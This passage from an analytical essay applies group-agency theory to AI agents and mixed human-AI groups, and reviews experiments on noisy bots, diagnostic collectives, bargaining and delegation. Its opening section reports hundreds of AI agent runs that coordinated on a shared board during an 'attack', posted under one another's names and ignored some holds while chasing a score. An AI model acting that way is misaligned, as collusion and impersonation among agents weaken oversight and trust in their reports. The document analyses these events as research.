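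The message board comes much closer. Its messages worked as a store of beliefs, including the false belief that the scoring would include a check on how the agents had reached their answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy it. Their work makes sense only given that belief, just as booking a taxi for six o'clock makes sense to someone who has read the wrong flight time. The agents could also correct the shared record. When one of them proposed an explanation for a series of crashes, others posted counterexamples and the idea lost support. When a promising new line of work appeared, hundreds switched to it within hours.

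The group is a more mixed case when judged by Pettit's five elements. It pursued its purpose flexibly, and most members went along with it. But it had no settled voice. Several coordinators gave orders, anyone could post under another's name, and some agents began signing messages so that others could verify the sender, but only on the last day. Its capacity for commitment was also patchy, because agents honoured some holds and ignored others. Early on 12 July many runs stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and activity collapsed, whereas a company that lost its managers would normally have a procedure for replacing them. The board was at most a short-lived and loosely organised group agent.

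Spiegel could reply that these were individuals who had aligned their intentions, and the investigators did explain the main events by tracing messages to particular agents. The volunteers are harder for an individualist to explain. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to take a risk for a result it will never see. The individualist can say that most volunteers had little to lose because they thought they had already lost their chance, and the agent that pulled out fits this account well. But having little to lose is not a reason to help, so the explanation also needs some concern for the others or a trained habit of cooperating. The volunteers weighed the group's gain against their own loss, much as Hogg and Jennings's firefighting agents did.

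The agents' constant use of "we" is poor evidence of team reasoning, because they also wrote "we" when they meant only themselves, as in "our own utility". An agent engages in team reasoning if it works out the best plan for the group and then does its part. Some of the volunteers reasoned this way, but agents that simply accepted an assignment may have been following instructions.

Of the 1,196 transcripts that a search linked to the board, 1,074 came from runs of a single research model and 122 from runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. That most runs used the same model may explain why the agents understood one another's terse messages so quickly, and why two of them separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours. There were two agents if we count by model, about 1,200 if we count by run, and perhaps one if we count by shared plan. Testing the research model in separate runs would measure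 habits common to all its runs, such as a willingness to help, but not what the group could learn from a member that had already stopped.

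## Does the answer change when people are in the group?

Almost all the groups so far consisted only of AI agents. People have different abilities and limits from AI agents, and they may treat a machine differently from another person. They also send AI agents to act for them, which raises the question of whose payoff the group should be trying to increase.

### Members who do not maximise utility

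An AI agent that assumes everyone else is perfectly rational can do badly in a group with people. Suppose each member guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the only equilibrium, everyone guesses 0, so 0 is the agent's best response if the others are perfectly rational. But if people guess high enough to bring the average to 36, the target is 24, and an agent that guessed 0 will probably lose.

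Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi therefore want machines that expect human error. People's mistakes follow patterns, so adding random noise to a model of a perfect chooser isn't enough. They cite evidence that models which include these patterns do better than models which treat the mistakes as noise. Gal and Grosz report a similar result from negotiations, where agents that allowed for people's altruism and selfishness did better than agents that used equilibrium strategies.

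People also read more slowly than AI agents. Forwarding every fact worked well for groups of language models, but a person who received everything that ten agents knew might miss the important part. Gal and Grosz give the example of a driving assistant that detects a traffic jam but has no information about the driver's planned route, so its warning may help or only distract. In a laboratory study they describe, a program that chose the most relevant information for each team member raised productivity and made the work feel lighter.

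### Random moves that help people coordinate

An AI agent can also help people by acting in ways that look irrational. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game on 230 networks, each with 20 positions. Every player chose green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. The group had five minutes to colour the network so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, and they all earned more the sooner the group solved the whole network.

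Groups often got stuck even though every player was choosing sensibly. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Whatever colour either picks, it will clash with a neighbour's. They can resolve the clash if one of the orange neighbours turns purple, which lets the green player next to them turn orange. But that orange neighbour may not be in a clash, and so may have no obvious reason to change colour.

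In most sessions, the researchers replaced three of the people with simple programs, or bots. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour that gave it the fewest clashes, except that some bots chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The researchers also varied the bots' positions, placing them where they had many neighbours, where they had few, or at random.

People playing without bots solved 20 of 30 networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots that acted at random 10 per cent of the time held the best-connected positions, groups solved 17 of 20, with a median time of 103 seconds. In the same positions, bots that never acted at random reduced the number of clashes but left groups stuck for longer. Bots with 30 per cent randomness got groups unstuck but caused more clashes overall. The 10 per cent bots also changed how people played with one another, so that even clashes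 between people with no link to a bot ended sooner.

None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position clearly beat people playing without bots, and each had only 20 sessions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on deceiving the players, because in a further experiment with 340 people, groups that knew about the bots took about as long as groups that didn't.

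A random move that causes a clash is a mistake when judged by itself, but a policy of occasionally making such moves raised everyone's expected earnings because pay depended on the whole network. Taylor's rule for games with a common payoff also uses randomness to escape an outcome that no single move can improve. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) found in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* that random choices help even in groups made up only of artificial agents.

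The common payoff may matter more. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, notes that people in real organisations often gain from solving their own local problem, whatever happens elsewhere. They may therefore refuse to give up a good local choice, much as a hunter may choose a guaranteed hare over an uncertain share of a stag.

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) found that even one simple bot could also increase cooperation in social dilemmas by intervening in the connections between people, including when people knew it was a bot.

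### Does the combination beat its best member?

There is much more evidence about accuracy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than the people alone, so the AI helped the people, but using only the better of the two would have helped more.

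When the people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Two tasks from the same laboratory show this contrast, even though they had the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
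| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Both tasks probably left room for improvement. If the people's errors and the AI's had been independent, someone who always knew which to trust would have been right about 88 per cent of the time on reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95 per cent on birds. The people came close to this limit on birds but fell far short of it on reviews.

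Combinations of people and AI lost accuracy mainly when people chose from a fixed set of options. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance.

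The average loss of 0.23 is out of date, because AI systems have improved greatly since mid-2023. Giving a person the final decision tended to lower accuracy on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Models now outperform people on many more tasks, which suggests that the problem has grown.

### Why a vote can succeed where advice fails

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult a language model and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could consult it missed most of the benefit it could have provided.

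Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined answers without asking anyone to take advice. They used 2,133 written cases, 40,762 sets of diagnoses from physicians, and the answers of five language models. Each physician or model gave a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. A formula gave a diagnosis more points when it was ranked higher and when its source had been more accurate on other cases.

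Suppose a model with a weight of 1 ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with a weight of 0.8 lists only the clot. Each diagnosis gets the full weight of anyone who ranks it first and half the weight of anyone who ranks it second. Pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot gets 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the clot wins, even though the physician is less accurate than the model.

Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved every model. Mixed groups also beat physician-only and model-only groups. Combining them helped because physicians and models made different errors. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases. Models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when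 they were wrong, which fits the correlated errors that Kohli and others measured.

A group can do better when its members make different errors, but it also needs a way to use those differences. The formula used both answers on every case, but a person with the final decision can ignore a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The open-ended task also helped, because wrong answers tend to differ from each other when there are more than 83,000 disorders to choose from, whereas two wrong answers are always the same when the only choice is between a real review and a fake one.

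Physicians can add less to newer models. The five models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which current models have surpassed. A model that missed the right diagnosis in only 5 per cent of cases could gain at most 5 percentage points from anyone's help. The cases were also selected partly for their educational value, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary practice.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found that people's errors were less alike when they had AI help during the task, although one might expect people who all consult the same AI to make the same mistakes. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8 per cent of the time and simulated committees voting by majority 70.5 per cent. The committees would have reached 75.6 per cent if their members' errors had been independent. With AI help, individuals were more accurate, and voting improved their accuracy by more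 than it did without AI.

### How people treat a player labelled as AI

Whether people think they are dealing with a machine can affect how they divide payoffs. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and groups kept the same members and labels for ten rounds. All the players were in fact human and none knew their own label, so a label could affect a player's earnings only through how the others responded to it.

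In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.73 a round on average and players labelled Human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18 per cent. Players labelled AI were part of the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled Human, but this exclusion explains less than a third of the gap. Players labelled AI also got less when they were included, even when all three players agreed. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

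The researchers told some groups that the AI players were acting independently and others that each was acting for a person. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second. The experiment can't rule out a modest difference, but it gives little reason to think people are more generous when a human client will bear the loss. Someone who sends an AI agent to bargain may therefore get a worse deal even if the agent bargains as well as they would. Gal and Grosz cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted computer agents as much as other people in negotiations but treated them less fairly.

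### Sending an agent to play

People may also behave differently when an agent acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used the same collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models, and set the risk of disaster at 90 per cent.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
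|---|---|
| **Six people** | 8 of 12 |
| **Six agents that people chose from a list** | 13 of 15 |
| **Six agents that people programmed** | 7 of 8 |
| **Three people and three agents** | 11 of 16 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), describes the five agents on the list. Three contributed a fixed amount each round, 0, 2 and 4 units respectively, until the group reached the target. The fourth contributed only if the other members had together put in at least 10 units in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had put in 10 or less.

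Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because a person who chooses an agent before the game starts can't later give in to temptation or retaliate against a selfish partner. But the samples were small, and even if delegation made no difference, the two delegating treatments would come out ahead by this much about one time in six by chance. The participants also wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people, and payoffs varied more when agents played. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that this inequality may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves.

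*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, and a group that missed its target of 80 had a 50 per cent risk of losing everything. Some people played for themselves, while others programmed an agent before the game and could change it only before an unexpected second game.

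People who delegated contributed in more rounds, but their groups were less precise and more unequal. When players could contribute any whole number of coins from 0 to 4, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves reached the target in each game. Groups that delegated succeeded significantly less often. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, delegating groups put in more, but their success rate did not differ significantly from that of groups that played for themselves.

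Small errors can greatly reduce a group's earnings in this game. A group that contributes exactly 80 coins keeps the other 80. A group that contributes 78 has 82 left but only a 50% chance of keeping them, so it keeps 41 on average. It would have done better to contribute nothing and keep 80 on average. More cooperation can therefore make a group less efficient if its members can't adjust their contributions during the game, as people who play it themselves can.

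The agents in both experiments followed simple rules that their owners had chosen. A language model can have its own habits, such as contributing about the same amount whatever the risk, so an owner who gave it vague instructions might be committing to those habits instead of a considered plan. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that delegation can encourage prosocial behaviour in some settings and dishonesty in others, partly because an agent may carry out instructions that a human proxy would refuse.

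People can also use agents without delegating to them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares agents that negotiate for people with agents that only advise or coach them. It warns that when people hand a shared task to agents, they can lose some of the awareness of one another's actions that they use to coordinate.

### Whose utility counts

Suppose two people and an AI agent split the 12 points in the bargaining game, with 4.5 for each person and 3 for the agent. If the agent acts for an absent client, all 12 points go to people and the deal is fully efficient. If nobody benefits from the agent's points, the same deal is only 75 per cent efficient, because people get 9 of a possible 12, and they would have done better to exclude the agent.

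Before measuring a group's efficiency, researchers therefore have to decide whose interests count. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, this means choosing the weights, including whether to give an AI agent any weight of its own. Simply adding up everyone's points, as researchers do when all the members are AI agents, would give a program's score the same importance as a person's income. Counting only the people present would leave out absent clients.

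Even when everyone agrees that a person's interests count, those interests may be unclear. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to find the lowest price but keeps paying extra for fast delivery. The instruction and the choices imply different utility functions, and the agent could follow either. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi leave open whether AI should correct human irrationality or adapt to it. To correct it, the agent needs a view of what the person would want without the error, which it can't get from a record of choices.

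A group can also do better by its own measure at a member's expense. Gal and Grosz discuss algorithms that send messages to keep volunteers working on citizen-science projects. A ride-sharing company could use the same method to keep drivers working when they are about to stop for the day. The company would complete more rides, but tired drivers would be on the road longer.

The other two standards depend less on this decision. Group accuracy stays well defined, because a diagnosis is right or wrong whoever made it. Interests matter only when some errors are worse than others, as when a doctor weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm. Group consistency also stays well defined, because we can check a mixed group's judgments for contradictions and its preferences for cycles, as we would any other group's. But we first have to decide whether the AI agent gets its own vote, votes for an absent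 client, or only advises the people who vote.
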